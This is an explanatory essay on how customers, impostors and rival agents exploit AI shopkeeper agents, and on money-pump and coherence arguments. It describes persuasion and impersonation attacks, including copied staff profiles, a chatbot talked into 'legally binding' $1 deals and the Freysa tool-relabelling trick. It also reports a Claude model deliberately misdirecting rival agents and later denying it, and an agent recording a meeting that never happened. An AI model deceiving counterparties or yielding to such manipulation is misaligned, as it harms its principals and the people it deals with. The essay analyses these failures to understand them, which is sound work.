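# How customers and trading partners exploit AI shopkeepers and marketplace agents, and what this shows about coherence

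## How an AI shopkeeper works and what counts as exploiting it

A shopkeeper agent is a language model that a firm puts in charge of a shop for days or months. It chooses the stock, sets the prices and answers customers, while people do the physical work. Since 2025, companies have run such agents in offices, in simulated markets and in at least one street-front store. Customers started trying to persuade the agents to give up money almost immediately, and often succeeded.

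Much of the evidence comes from two San Francisco companies: Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and Andon Labs. Andon Labs builds tests of how well models work on their own, mostly for AI labs, and also runs real businesses managed by AI agents. Its *Safety Report* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users, a little over $14,000 in total sales and no meaningful profit from any agent.

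That was in August 2025. Andon Labs now has a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He is a founder describing his own product, but the failures of 2025 still belong to an early stage of the technology. They matter here mainly because people recorded them in such detail.

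### One request, step by step

The best-documented shop is the one in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. For about a month in 2025 the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the nickname Claudius, ran a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. (It lost money.) One employee asked whether the shop could stock Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. Anthropic published the request and the result without the log in between, but the set-up fixes most of the path:

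1. The message arrives in Slack, the workplace chat program where Claudius dealt with its customers.
2. A program puts together a text for the model: the shop's standing instructions, the recent run of messages and tool results, and the new request.
3. The model runs once on that text. This is a model call. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has nothing to go on except the text in front of it.
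4. The output can be a request to use a tool, here a web search for sellers or a look at the notes for the shop's current balance. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.
5. After a few rounds the output is an answer to the customer, and the program posts it.
6. The model can also write a note for later, such as the name of a supplier. Then the next message comes in.

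*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper on the simulated vending business that preceded the office shop, describes the simplest kind of agent as little more than this loop. The scaffold is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the instructions, tools, stored notes, and any approval steps or other agents.

According to its short instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, was supposed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions included a starting balance, a name, an email address and the locations of the machine and the storeroom. They also included a warning against oversized orders, since the machine held about ten products per slot. Andon Labs' staff would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. The instructions ended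 with a request to be concise. The excerpt that Anthropic published does not mention discounts, a lowest acceptable price or how to tell who is writing.

Claudius had a web search, an email tool, a notebook, the Slack channel and control over the prices at the checkout. The email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the model. So in this first version, customers were the only people trading with the shop who had much reason to take advantage of it. They only had to persuade Claudius to get a discount, because it could lower prices without asking anyone.

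### What one call passes on to the next

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account in one call, a limit called its context window. Anthropic gave Claudius a notebook because the full history of the shop would not have fit. In most of their simulations, Backlund and Petersson set the limit at the last 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, filled that space after 51 simulated days on average. After that, every new message pushed out an old one, and an agreement made with a supplier in the first week was lost unless the model had written it down.

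Designers have two main remedies, compaction and memory. In compaction, a term from Anthropic's guidance for developers, a summary replaces the conversation when it gets long, and the agent carries on from the summary. Memory consists of notes that the agent writes to storage outside the context window and can look up later. Current designs combine the two. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days. The agent has fixed instructions, 18 tools, a notebook that survives compaction, and a new report each morning on cash, stock and sales.

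The standing instructions therefore carry the broad aim, make a profit, into every call. Anything more specific has a harder time. That a customer has already had a refund, or that the shop has stopped giving discounts, will affect Thursday's decision only if an earlier call recorded it and Thursday's call has the record in its text. There are several ways for this to go wrong, and all of them have happened:

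- The agent writes notes and never reads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business in Vending-Bench and did not retrieve any of it, though Backlund and Petersson allow that the writing itself may have helped the model reason.
- The note exists and the agent does not look for it. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports.
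- The agent corrects an error once and the correction does not last. On day 163 of an AutoVend run, the model GLM-5.3-Flash requested four deliveries of four units each from a warehouse that held three units. The simulator refused, and the agent sent out the three. On day 168 it made the same four requests and then the same repair.
- The note is false. Claudius's notebook at one point recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

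There is only weak evidence that these agents fail because their context windows fill up. Across nine models in Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day the window filled up and the day the agent stopped selling anything. When they gave one small model a bigger window, it did worse. These are only nine averages, from early-2025 models, but they suggest that an agent can have a fact in its window and still fail to act on it. Andon Labs saw something similar in its real shops, where agents gave discounts against explicit instructions, and a plain reminder about profit from staff or a well-meaning customer helped bring them back on track.

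### Who decides

In the first Project Vend shop, the same agent talked to customers and decided whether to grant their requests. A scaffold can split these jobs between agents. Andon Labs later ran a shop in which two agents handled daily operations under a third that acted as chief executive, and Anthropic put a manager agent over Claudius in the project's second phase. A customer who persuades the shopkeeper must then persuade the manager too, at least indirectly, through whatever the shopkeeper passes on. How much this protects the shop depends on how different the two agents are. If both run on the same model, a story that persuades one may well persuade the other.

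A human approval step is a different sort of barrier, because it can stop a bad deal after the agent has agreed to it. Andon Labs' link to Slack used to show its agents only the display name of each user. Some people noticed this, made a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee, and got the agent to agree to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A human still had to make the final purchase, so no order went out and Andon Labs lost nothing. A count of losses would leave this case out, but it is among the most useful for understanding how the agent makes its choices.

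Approval steps also make it harder to tell who made a decision. Luna recommended dismissing the worker who kept arriving late, but Andon Labs had prompted the review, and its staff checked the recommendation and carried it out. Headlines still described this as an AI firing someone. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a clerk there felt he was more or less running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

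### Exploitation, mistakes and fair bargains

Exploitation here means that a counterparty deliberately uses an agent's weakness to gain at the expense of the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for and whose money it spends. Shopkeeper agents also lose plenty of money in other ways, and Project Vend's first month included examples of nearly every kind of loss.

Employees exploited Claudius by coaxing it over Slack into issuing discount codes, cutting prices it had already quoted and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube. The weakness they exploited was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the person it is talking to even when that makes it less truthful or worse at its task. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to give in.

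Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost, and sold them at a loss. By itself, this is a business mistake that a careless human might make. For a while it also told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. The shop could lose money through this fabrication, but no customer caused it. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The offer was fair, and the shop would have profited from accepting it. Haggling isn't exploitation either. The human volunteer who played Vending-Bench for comparison tried to negotiate prices with the suppliers, which is a fair way to do business.

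Mistakes and exploitation can be hard to tell apart. An underpriced cube starts as a mistake, but a customer who notices the error and comes back for ten more is exploiting it. The sales record looks the same either way, so intent has to be judged from the conversation, if someone kept it. The agent's own complaints are not reliable evidence of exploitation. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and shipping nothing, and escalated to demanding compensation within one second. The supplier had shipped the goods, but Haiku had checked the storeroom only once, before they arrived.

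Customers are the most common exploiters in the real shops. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the second phase, they try to buy gold bars below market value, among other things. Suppliers can be exploiters in Vending-Bench 2, a later version of the simulation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as adding adversarial suppliers to a full simulated year of trading. Impostors, like the people behind the $5 MacBooks, gain by claiming the authority of someone the agent has reason to obey.

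Rivals can also exploit an AI shopkeeper. In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reports that a Claude model deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to competitors that were desperate for stock. The bad advice is exploitation by any definition. The markup is harder to classify, since a human shopkeeper with empty shelves might have paid it too. It is similarly unclear whether the last kind of exploiter, an agent running on a stronger model, is exploiting the weaker agent, since it may simply be better at bargaining.

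The real shops are an imperfect guide to how often customers exploit AI shopkeepers, because their customers mostly work at AI companies and many were trying to break the system for fun or to help its makers. Andon Labs saw several attempts on most days at every site. It welcomed them as free safety testing but conceded that they made the setting somewhat less realistic. A corner shop with the same agent would probably face fewer attacks, though some might come from people who meant to keep the money.

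The losses raise the question of whether the whole system, meaning the model together with its instructions, notes and tools, lacks coherent preferences. Coherence means making choices that fit one consistent ranking of outcomes and one consistent set of beliefs. A shop that gives things away could still be coherent if it always ranked a happy customer above a profit. Claudius seems less consistent than that, because it announced the end of discount codes and was offering them again within days. Anthropic and Andon Labs have since added better records, stricter procedures, managers and human checks, and the shops lose less. A second question is whether these repairs made the systems more coherent or only harder to exploit, since a person who blocks a $5 laptop sale prevents the loss without making the agent any less willing to agree to the next one.

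## When losing money shows incoherent preferences

One bad trade can't show that an agent's preferences are incoherent. An agent that sells a laptop for $5 may want to get rid of laptops. It takes several choices to find out whether a single ranking of outcomes fits them all.

A well-known philosophical argument shows that, under certain conditions, an agent whose preferences are incoherent because they go in a circle will pay money and get nothing in return. The shop reports start with the loss instead. Inferring incoherent preferences from a loss is harder, because a shop can lose money to a customer for many other reasons.

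### The money pump

Suppose a shopkeeper agent has room for one more crate of drinks. It prefers cola to lemonade, lemonade to iced tea, and iced tea to cola, and would pay $1 to swap a crate for one it prefers. It starts with the cola.

1. A supplier offers iced tea in exchange for the cola and $1. The agent prefers iced tea to cola, so it accepts.
2. The supplier offers lemonade in exchange for the iced tea and $1. The agent prefers lemonade to iced tea, so it accepts again.
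3. The supplier offers cola in exchange for the lemonade and $1, and the agent accepts that too.

The agent now has its cola back and is $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the supplier can repeat the same trades, a cycle known as a money pump. If the agent had preferred cola to iced tea, it would have refused the first trade, and no other order of offers would have led it to end up paying for the drink it started with.

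Reasonable comparisons can easily lead to these preferences, even though they look silly written in a row. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S., whose department head offers him three jobs: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. When two jobs are $500 apart, Mr. S. prefers the higher rank, because the prestige outweighs the small difference in pay. When they are $1,000 apart, he prefers the money. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate professor for a small payment, and then to full professor for another $25. But Mr. S. prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, so the department head can charge him again to move back. A language model could form the same kind of preferences by comparing one pair of drinks on profit margin and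 the next pair on popularity.

Davidson and colleagues also gave an argument that doesn't need a department head. They took a choice to be rational when the chooser doesn't prefer any of the alternatives to it. Mr. S. can't choose rationally in this sense, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another. So the fault lies in his preferences, and the lost money only illustrates it. An agent with circular preferences has the same fault even if it never meets a crooked supplier and loses no money.

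### The Dutch book

A similar argument applies to beliefs. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept on it. He pointed out that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a clever bettor can offer them a set of bets on which they lose whatever happens. Philosophers now call such a set a Dutch book.

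Suppose a shopkeeper agent puts the chance that Friday's delivery will arrive on time at 60%, but when someone asks for the chance that it will be late, the agent also says 60%. A customer sells the agent two vouchers, one that pays $10 if the delivery is on time and another that pays $10 if it is late. By the agent's own estimates each voucher is worth $6, so it pays $12 for the pair. Exactly one voucher will pay out, so the agent loses $2 whether or not the delivery is on time.

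The customer can also make a sure profit when the agent's two estimates add up to less than 100%. If they were 40% and 40%, the customer would buy both vouchers from the agent for $8 and collect $10. The sure profit disappears only when the estimates add up to exactly 100%. Traders call a sure profit from contradictory prices arbitrage, and it doesn't have to involve any uncertainty. If a shop sells a gift box for $10 and buys back the contents for $12, anyone who notices can make $2.

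An agent can also lose money because its beliefs are wrong, even if they are consistent with one another. Suppose it thinks a supplier has a 90% chance of delivering on time, when the supplier is actually late half the time. If the agent bets on this estimate, it will lose money on average, but it will win some of the bets. Someone else can be sure of a profit whatever the supplier does only if the agent's beliefs contradict one another.

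### What the money pump takes for granted

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the argument at book length. He retells the story of the three jobs with a dean who takes $20 per trade, or $60 per lap, but concedes that this version isn't very convincing. He thinks a money pump must meet stricter conditions to show that someone is irrational. The agent's preferences must stay the same throughout, and the agent must know in advance every trade on offer and what each would leave it with. The exploiter must not rely on anything the agent doesn't know, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

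Many shop losses don't meet these conditions. For example, the people who got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 knew that their Slack profile was a copy, but the agent didn't.

The same conditions also protect the agent with the crate of cola. Suppose it knows that the three offers are coming and that the supplier will leave if it refuses one. It can then reason backwards from the last offer. If it held the lemonade, it would pay to get the cola back, so accepting the lemonade means ending up with the cola and $3 less than it started with. It would rather keep the iced tea, so it pays $1 for the iced tea and refuses the next trade, having bought something it wanted at a price it was willing to pay.

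Gustafsson avoids this by changing the order of the offers. The agent has a crate of cola, and the supplier asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, the supplier will offer to swap the cola for lemonade, free of charge. If the agent refuses that as well, the supplier will offer to swap the cola for iced tea, also free. The agent knows all of this, so it can see that it would accept the iced tea at the end, since it prefers iced tea to cola. It would do better to take the lemonade one step earlier, since it prefers lemonade to iced tea. And it would do better still to pay the $1 now, since it prefers cola to lemonade even at that price. This time the agent pays because it looks ahead, although it could have kept the cola for nothing by refusing every offer.

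The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that the agent in the standard money pump seems to treat each choice as the last it will ever make. That assumption is strange for a person, but it can be nearly true of a shopkeeper agent, because the model's input on Thursday may not include the record of Monday's swap.

Forgetting isn't enough to create a money pump, though. An agent with a consistent ranking of the three drinks would refuse to pay to swap its drink for a worse one, however little it remembered. An agent with circular preferences might notice that it had already been round the cycle once, and forgetting removes that defence. Forgetting also exposes an agent to ordinary tricks, such as a customer claiming a second refund for the same can, but those work because the agent has a false belief about what has already happened.

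If preferences would force an agent, in any possible situation, to pay for something it could have kept for free, Gustafsson counts them as irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet a supplier like this. So a trading record without such losses doesn't prove much about an agent's preferences, since the agent may just not have met a supplier who could exploit them.

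### Measuring contradictions in real purchases

Economists rarely get to offer people trades in a loop, but they have records of what people bought and at what prices. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) expresses the money pump as a number calculated from such records.

Suppose a buyer gets cola and crisps each week. In the first week, cola costs $1 a can and crisps cost $2 a bag, and the buyer spends $10 on 2 cans and 4 bags. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the buyer spends $10 on 4 cans and 2 bags.

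In the first week, the buyer chose the first bundle even though the second would have cost only $8 and left it with $2. In the second week, it chose the second bundle even though the first would have cost $8, again leaving $2. If the buyer's tastes are stable and it prefers more to less, no ranking of the two bundles fits both choices.

Someone who noticed this could buy the crisp-heavy bundle for $8 in the second week and sell it to the buyer for $10, its first-week price. They could also buy the cola-heavy bundle for $8 in the first week and sell it to the buyer for $10, its second-week price. They would make a $4 profit from the $20 the buyer spent, so the money pump index is 4/20, or 20%.

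In general, write p_k for the prices at purchase k and x_k for the bundle bought, so that p_k·x_k is what the bundle cost. A cycle is a series of purchases in which the buyer could each time have afforded the next bundle in the series, with the last purchase leading back to the first, and in which at least one of those alternatives was strictly cheaper. Then:

money pump index = sum of p_k·(x_k − x_(k+1)) ÷ sum of p_k·x_k

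Echenique and colleagues applied this to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern American city, from June 1991 to June 1993. Four in five of the households (396) contradicted themselves at least once, so an AI shopkeeper that did the same would be behaving like most of them. Most of the contradictions were small, with the index centred on about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 out of an average $213 a month.

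They then checked whether faulty data could explain even that much. The stores' records contained shelf prices, which sometimes differ from what customers pay. So the researchers calculated how large an index random price errors could produce for perfectly consistent households. They could not rule out that such errors explained all the inconsistency they measured. But they acknowledged that their test tends to miss inconsistent buyers, so this is only weak evidence that the households were consistent.

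An older measure, from the economist Sydney Afriat, is based on how much waste one has to tolerate in each purchase before the contradiction disappears. For the cola and crisps this is also 20%, but the two measures can differ greatly on longer cycles, because Afriat's index depends only on the purchase with the least waste, while the money pump index adds up the waste across the whole cycle. Echenique and colleagues constructed a cycle of three purchases in which the money pump index can be made arbitrarily close to 100% while Afriat's index registers almost no violation.

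The number of possible cycles also creates a practical difficulty, since 26 periods of purchases per household give about 4 × 10²⁵ of them. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment with the same title, showed that calculating the average or median index over all of a buyer's cycles is impractical for large datasets. A busy shop could easily produce such a dataset in a few months. The basic idea has held up, however. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two ideas of what it means to maximise utility, and explains in what senses the amount of money a pump can extract usefully measures how far a consumer falls short of maximising utility.

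Unlike a household, a shop buys for other people, so the index makes sense for an AI shopkeeper only if demand held steady or the calculation allows for changes in demand. If the office wanted crisps in the first week and cola in the second, the purchases in the example were good management.

A low index also doesn't mean a shop is well run. An agent that consistently pays double for everything because it never looks for another supplier may still have an index of zero when it goes bankrupt.

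### Other ways to lose money to a counterparty

When a customer or supplier exploits an AI shopkeeper, at least seven explanations don't require circular preferences. Several can apply at once, and the transcript of one sale often fits more than one. Telling them apart usually takes a second trial with one thing changed.

| Explanation | Example | What would tell it apart from incoherent preferences |
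|---|---|---|
| False belief | The agent thinks a metal cube cost $20 when it cost $60, and sells it for $30. | Show the agent the true cost and repeat the offer. It now refuses. |
| Miscalculation | The agent has the right costs and adds them up wrongly. | Give it a calculator. The losses stop, and a check of earlier sums finds mistakes in the shop's favour too. |
| Random variation between calls | The agent refuses a discount and grants it when the customer asks again in the same words. | Run the identical text many times. The answers scatter, and they don't form a circle. |
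| A goal other than profit | The agent gives away snacks to please customers. | Vary the cost of the gift. The agent is generous up to about the same limit each time. |
| A goal that changed | The agent stocks up on health food, gets new instructions and sells it off at a loss. | Compare choices before and after the change. Each set fits one ranking, and the agent doesn't drift back. |
| Failure to check identity | The agent obeys a customer who has copied a staff member's profile. | Send the same request from an account that plainly belongs to a customer. The agent refuses. |
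| Disagreement between components | One agent promises free delivery and another sets prices on the assumption that customers pay for it. | Put the same choices to each agent separately. Each is consistent, but they disagree with each other. |

Failure to check identity is strictly a kind of false belief, since the agent is wrong about who is asking. It has its own row because correcting the agent's beliefs about prices and costs would not fix it. Prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, belongs in the same row because the agent mistakes a stranger's words for its principal's.

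Random variation is harder to separate from incoherence than the table suggests. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so two calls on the same text can give different answers. Suppose that in a third of calls the agent ranks cola first, lemonade second and iced tea last. In another third it ranks lemonade first, then iced tea, then cola, and in the remaining third iced tea first, then cola, then lemonade. The ranking in each call is coherent, but across calls the agent will choose cola over lemonade, lemonade over iced tea, and iced tea over cola, each two times out of three. Anyone who tests one pair of drinks per call will therefore find circular preferences.

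To detect circular preferences, a tester has to get all three comparisons from the same call, and repeat the call many times. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A within single calls, the preferences behind those answers are circular. If the circle appears only when answers from different calls are combined, the model ranks the options consistently within each call, but its ranking changes between calls.

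Davidson and colleagues saw this problem in Mr. S., whose choices also happened one after another. Each choice might have come from a rational ranking that he held only at that moment. They thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a lasting disposition of a person, a family or a firm, with individual choices as evidence for it. On that view, a shop whose ranking changes with every call doesn't have a coherent preference among the three drinks, even though the ranking in each call is coherent. This seems the right standard for a shop, since a customer who is refused can keep asking until a call produces a yes.

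Claims that an agent's goals changed need a similar check. Davidson and colleagues would have withdrawn their verdict on Mr. S. if they had learned that he changed his mind about the first and last jobs partway through. That's fair, but anyone who can claim a change of mind after every trade will never count as incoherent. It helps to look for a cause outside the trade, such as new instructions or news about demand. If an agent ends discounts on Monday, grants one on Tuesday because a customer insisted and regrets it on Wednesday, saying that its goal changed only redescribes the inconsistency.

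A different goal explains an agent's losses only if it also fits the agent's other choices. If Claudius valued happy customers more than profit, it should have traded one for the other at a fairly steady rate. An agent that gives up $50 to please one customer but won't give up $2 to please another just like them, with the same facts both times, doesn't have a steady rate. The agent could still be coherent if it cares about some hidden difference between the two customers, but anyone who claims this has to identify the difference.

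The clearest evidence of incoherence would come from an agent that repeatedly paid to trade in a circle even though it had the right costs and a calculator, knew who it was dealing with, worked under fixed instructions and could see every offer in advance. None of the seven explanations would account for that behavior.

### Does any behaviour fit some ranking?

Even that experiment wouldn't convince everyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning some assignment of scores to outcomes. Grace (2021) sets out this argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* in order to answer it. A creature that just twitches on the ground gets the highest possible score at every moment if whatever it does in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A situation here means the entire history of the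 world so far. In the same way, an agent that pays $3 to get its own cola back might have wanted exactly that series of swaps, just as people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home can want the whole trip without being exploited by the airline.

Shah was arguing against the idea that coherence arguments alone show that advanced AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. But if he is right that coherence rules out no behaviour, then no sales record can prove a shopkeeper agent incoherent. The logic is hard to dispute, because an agent that gives in to every persistent customer can be described as preferring to give in to them.

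Gustafsson replies by limiting what counts as a different outcome. If "cola" and "cola that I could have kept for free" are different outcomes, an agent can escape every money pump, but then no series of choices could be irrational. He therefore distinguishes two outcomes only when it is rational to care about the difference. The trip to Paris passes this test because a weekend there is worth having, but it isn't rational to care, for its own sake, about having gone round a circle of crates. This works well for soft drinks, but it requires a judgement about what it is reasonable to want, which a purely formal test of coherence was supposed to avoid.

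Grace gives a different reply, that an agent's coherence depends on both its behaviour and the preferences and beliefs that actually produce it. She imagines an assistant bot that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes it paid extra for. Judged by its behaviour alone, the bot might be coherent, since it might enjoy talking to the gym's sales bot or like agreeing to things. But if it has only preferences for a membership, for a better one and for keeping the user's money, and the strengths of these preferences vary from one comparison to the next, then it is incoherent, even if some strange utility function fits its choices.

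Her other example is two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but people who know about the disagreement would expect the second car to move eventually.

The weak spot, as Grace acknowledges, is that it isn't obvious what inside a creature counts as a preference. This is a serious problem for language models, because an agent's written reasoning can offer some clues but may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. It is more practical to test whether the supposed preference predicts new choices, which a utility function made up afterwards to fit past choices can't do. If the gym bot really likes agreeing to things, it should also agree to a cheaper membership, or to cancelling the whole deal.

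Another advantage of shops is that someone outside the agent has preferences too. Grace gives the example of a person who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys them one for $15 on a Tuesday because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be fully coherent, but it and the person have together wasted money. For a firm that runs an AI shopkeeper, judging the results by the owner's preferences may be the more useful test, because the firm knows it wanted a profit. But this doesn't measure the agent's coherence, since a shop can fail its owner completely while its agent coherently pursues something the owner never asked for.

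### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can have gaps in its ranking of options and still avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had. He concluded that nobody has proved what defenders of coherence often say, that an agent risks such losses unless its choices fit a single complete ranking.

A gap differs from a tie in that adding a dollar to one of two tied options makes it the better one, while adding a dollar to one of two options with a gap between them still leaves the agent with no preference. For example, a shopkeeper agent might have no preference between a $20 profit and a new regular customer, and still have none when the profit rises to $21. It prefers $21 to $20, but it has no way of weighing either profit against the new customer.

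An agent with these preferences can avoid being money-pumped. Suppose it gives up a deal worth $21 for the regular customer, then gives up the customer for a deal worth $20. Its preferences allow both trades, because it has no preference between the customer and either deal, but together the trades lose it a dollar. Thornley's solution is that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having turned down $21, it refuses $20 and keeps the customer, and its preferences still have the same gaps. A committee whose members each hold a veto can behave in much the same way.

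Gustafsson, who thinks that rational preferences must be complete, accepts that this kind of pump doesn't force the agent to lose. He also points out that it is a poor way to make money, since the agent may stop halfway and leave the exploiter with a trade they didn't want. His main objection would be to Thornley's rule, because he thinks a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, and the $21 is gone. Others object that the rule can make an agent refuse trades it would otherwise be free to accept. Some think Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since there are theorems showing that agents who avoid particular kinds of self-defeating behaviour have particular kinds of consistency.

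Thornley seems to be right on the narrow point that an agent can avoid sure losses without a complete ranking, as long as it is willing to let its past choices limit its present ones. To do this, a shopkeeper agent has to know what it has turned down, which philosophers usually assume their agents do. Its scaffold therefore has to record the refusals and show them to the model when they are relevant. Without that record, the agent may take the $20.

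The same method works for circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers cola to lemonade, lemonade to iced tea, and iced tea to cola. If it keeps a list of its past trades and refuses any trade that would complete a loop, it will never pay to get its own cola back, but its preferences can stay circular for years.

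## Case reports from shops and sales agents in real use

Real shops rarely repeat an offer with only one thing changed, so their records can't establish why an agent gave in to a customer. The records do show what people asked for, what the agent agreed to and who ended up with the money, which can differ greatly. In some of the most famous cases, the agent promised the customer a spectacular deal, but the customer received nothing beyond the promise.

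### Promises without payment

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, persuaded the chatbot to agree with anything a customer wrote and to describe each answer as legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer took the chatbot down after Bakke posted screenshots and other people rushed to try it, and Bakke didn't get a car.

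We can learn little from this case about how an AI shopkeeper values money. The chatbot was there to answer questions, kept no accounts and couldn't complete a sale, so the dealer lost no money when it agreed to the price, though there was some embarrassment. The case is better evidence of how easily a customer's instructions could override a firm's in 2023. It also illustrates how such stories reach the public, since people share screenshots of a chatbot agreeing to sell a car for a dollar but not of one politely declining.

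A small British business came closer to losing money. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, retells a February 2026 post on a Reddit legal advice forum. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the firm's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When it reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code that it had no authority to issue. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer typed it into the comments and paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

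The evidence for this is a single social media post, but the mechanism is plausible. The customer had an hour to persuade the chatbot, but nothing said in the chat could change which codes the ordering system accepted. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's Project Vend, had no such safeguard because it controlled the prices at its own checkout.

A firm may also have to honour a promise that its chatbot was not authorised to make. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a firm is bound by its agent's actions if it has led a reasonable customer to believe the agent may take them, whatever limits it has privately set. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument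 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Moffatt, though, honestly believed what the airline's chatbot told him and followed its instructions. A customer who has spent an hour pushing up a discount would find it harder to claim that he reasonably relied on it, and Hinojosa acknowledges that his conduct made the British case simpler to resolve. So the law may protect firms better against the most blatant exploitation than against honest customers who believe an ordinary mistake.

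### A prize for persuading an agent

Freysa, an online game that began in November 2024, gave a language model control of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to hand the money over. Anyone could pay a fee to send the model a message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The fee started at about $10 and rose over time. On the 482nd attempt, a player convinced the model that its tool for paying money out was for accepting money, and then offered a $100 donation. The model used the tool, which sent the player the whole pot of about $47,000.

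The model seems to have thought it was accepting a gift, which would have been consistent with its instructions, rather than to have decided that this player deserved the money. That makes this a case of false belief, although the belief was about what a tool did, not about prices or costs. The model could have preferred throughout to keep the money rather than give it away.

Freysa is one of the few cases in this section with a published count of failed attempts. That count doesn't put the chance of success at 1 in 482, because players could learn from one another's messages and the game stopped as soon as someone won. Even so, a long run of refusals is little comfort to a shop owner when one success can cost the whole balance.

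### What customers took from Claudius

Claudius ran Anthropic's office shop for a month in spring 2025. It could both make promises and deliver on them, so customers had something to gain, and they took a lot from it. Claudius caused even more obvious losses on its own.

The tungsten cubes belong partly to both groups. An employee asked for one as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius was soon selling what it called specialty metal items. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net value to a large batch of cubes that Claudius bought and then priced below cost. Customers created the demand, and some may well have known what tungsten costs, but Claudius would have lost money at these prices even if every buyer had been honest.

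Customers got discount codes and free items just by asking, and Claudius then let other people use the same discounts. Anthropic hasn't published a total for the discounts and gifts, so it's impossible to say how much of the loss came from them.

Claudius also made mistakes that customers didn't cause. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. It also failed to take up the offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack of Irn-Bru.

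The missed Irn-Bru sale fits poorly with the theory that Claudius put happy customers above profit. Buying the drink would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85, so an agent that cared most about either pleasing people or making money should have accepted the offer. A failure to recognise a good deal explains the missed sale better than an unusual goal does.

Anthropic's employees also had a 25% discount. One of them questioned whether this was wise when 99% of the shop's customers worked at Anthropic. If that figure is taken literally, the discount cut prices across the whole shop by almost 25%. Claudius could have offset this by raising list prices by a third, but it hardly ever raised a price. It called the objection an excellent point, and the conversation led to the ban on discount codes that Claudius dropped within days.

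Forgetting may partly explain why Claudius didn't keep to its new pricing policy. But Claudius had decided on the policy in much the same way as it had granted the discounts, by agreeing when an employee pressed a point. The next people to press a point presumably wanted discounts. If so, Claudius never really adopted a pricing policy and just agreed with whoever was talking to it. Anthropic doesn't report whether the new policy was in the model's context window when it granted the next discount, which we would need to know to choose between these explanations.

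Claudius could refuse customers, and did when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. Developers train models at length to refuse dangerous requests, but probably train them much less to refuse a friendly colleague who wants 25% off a snack.

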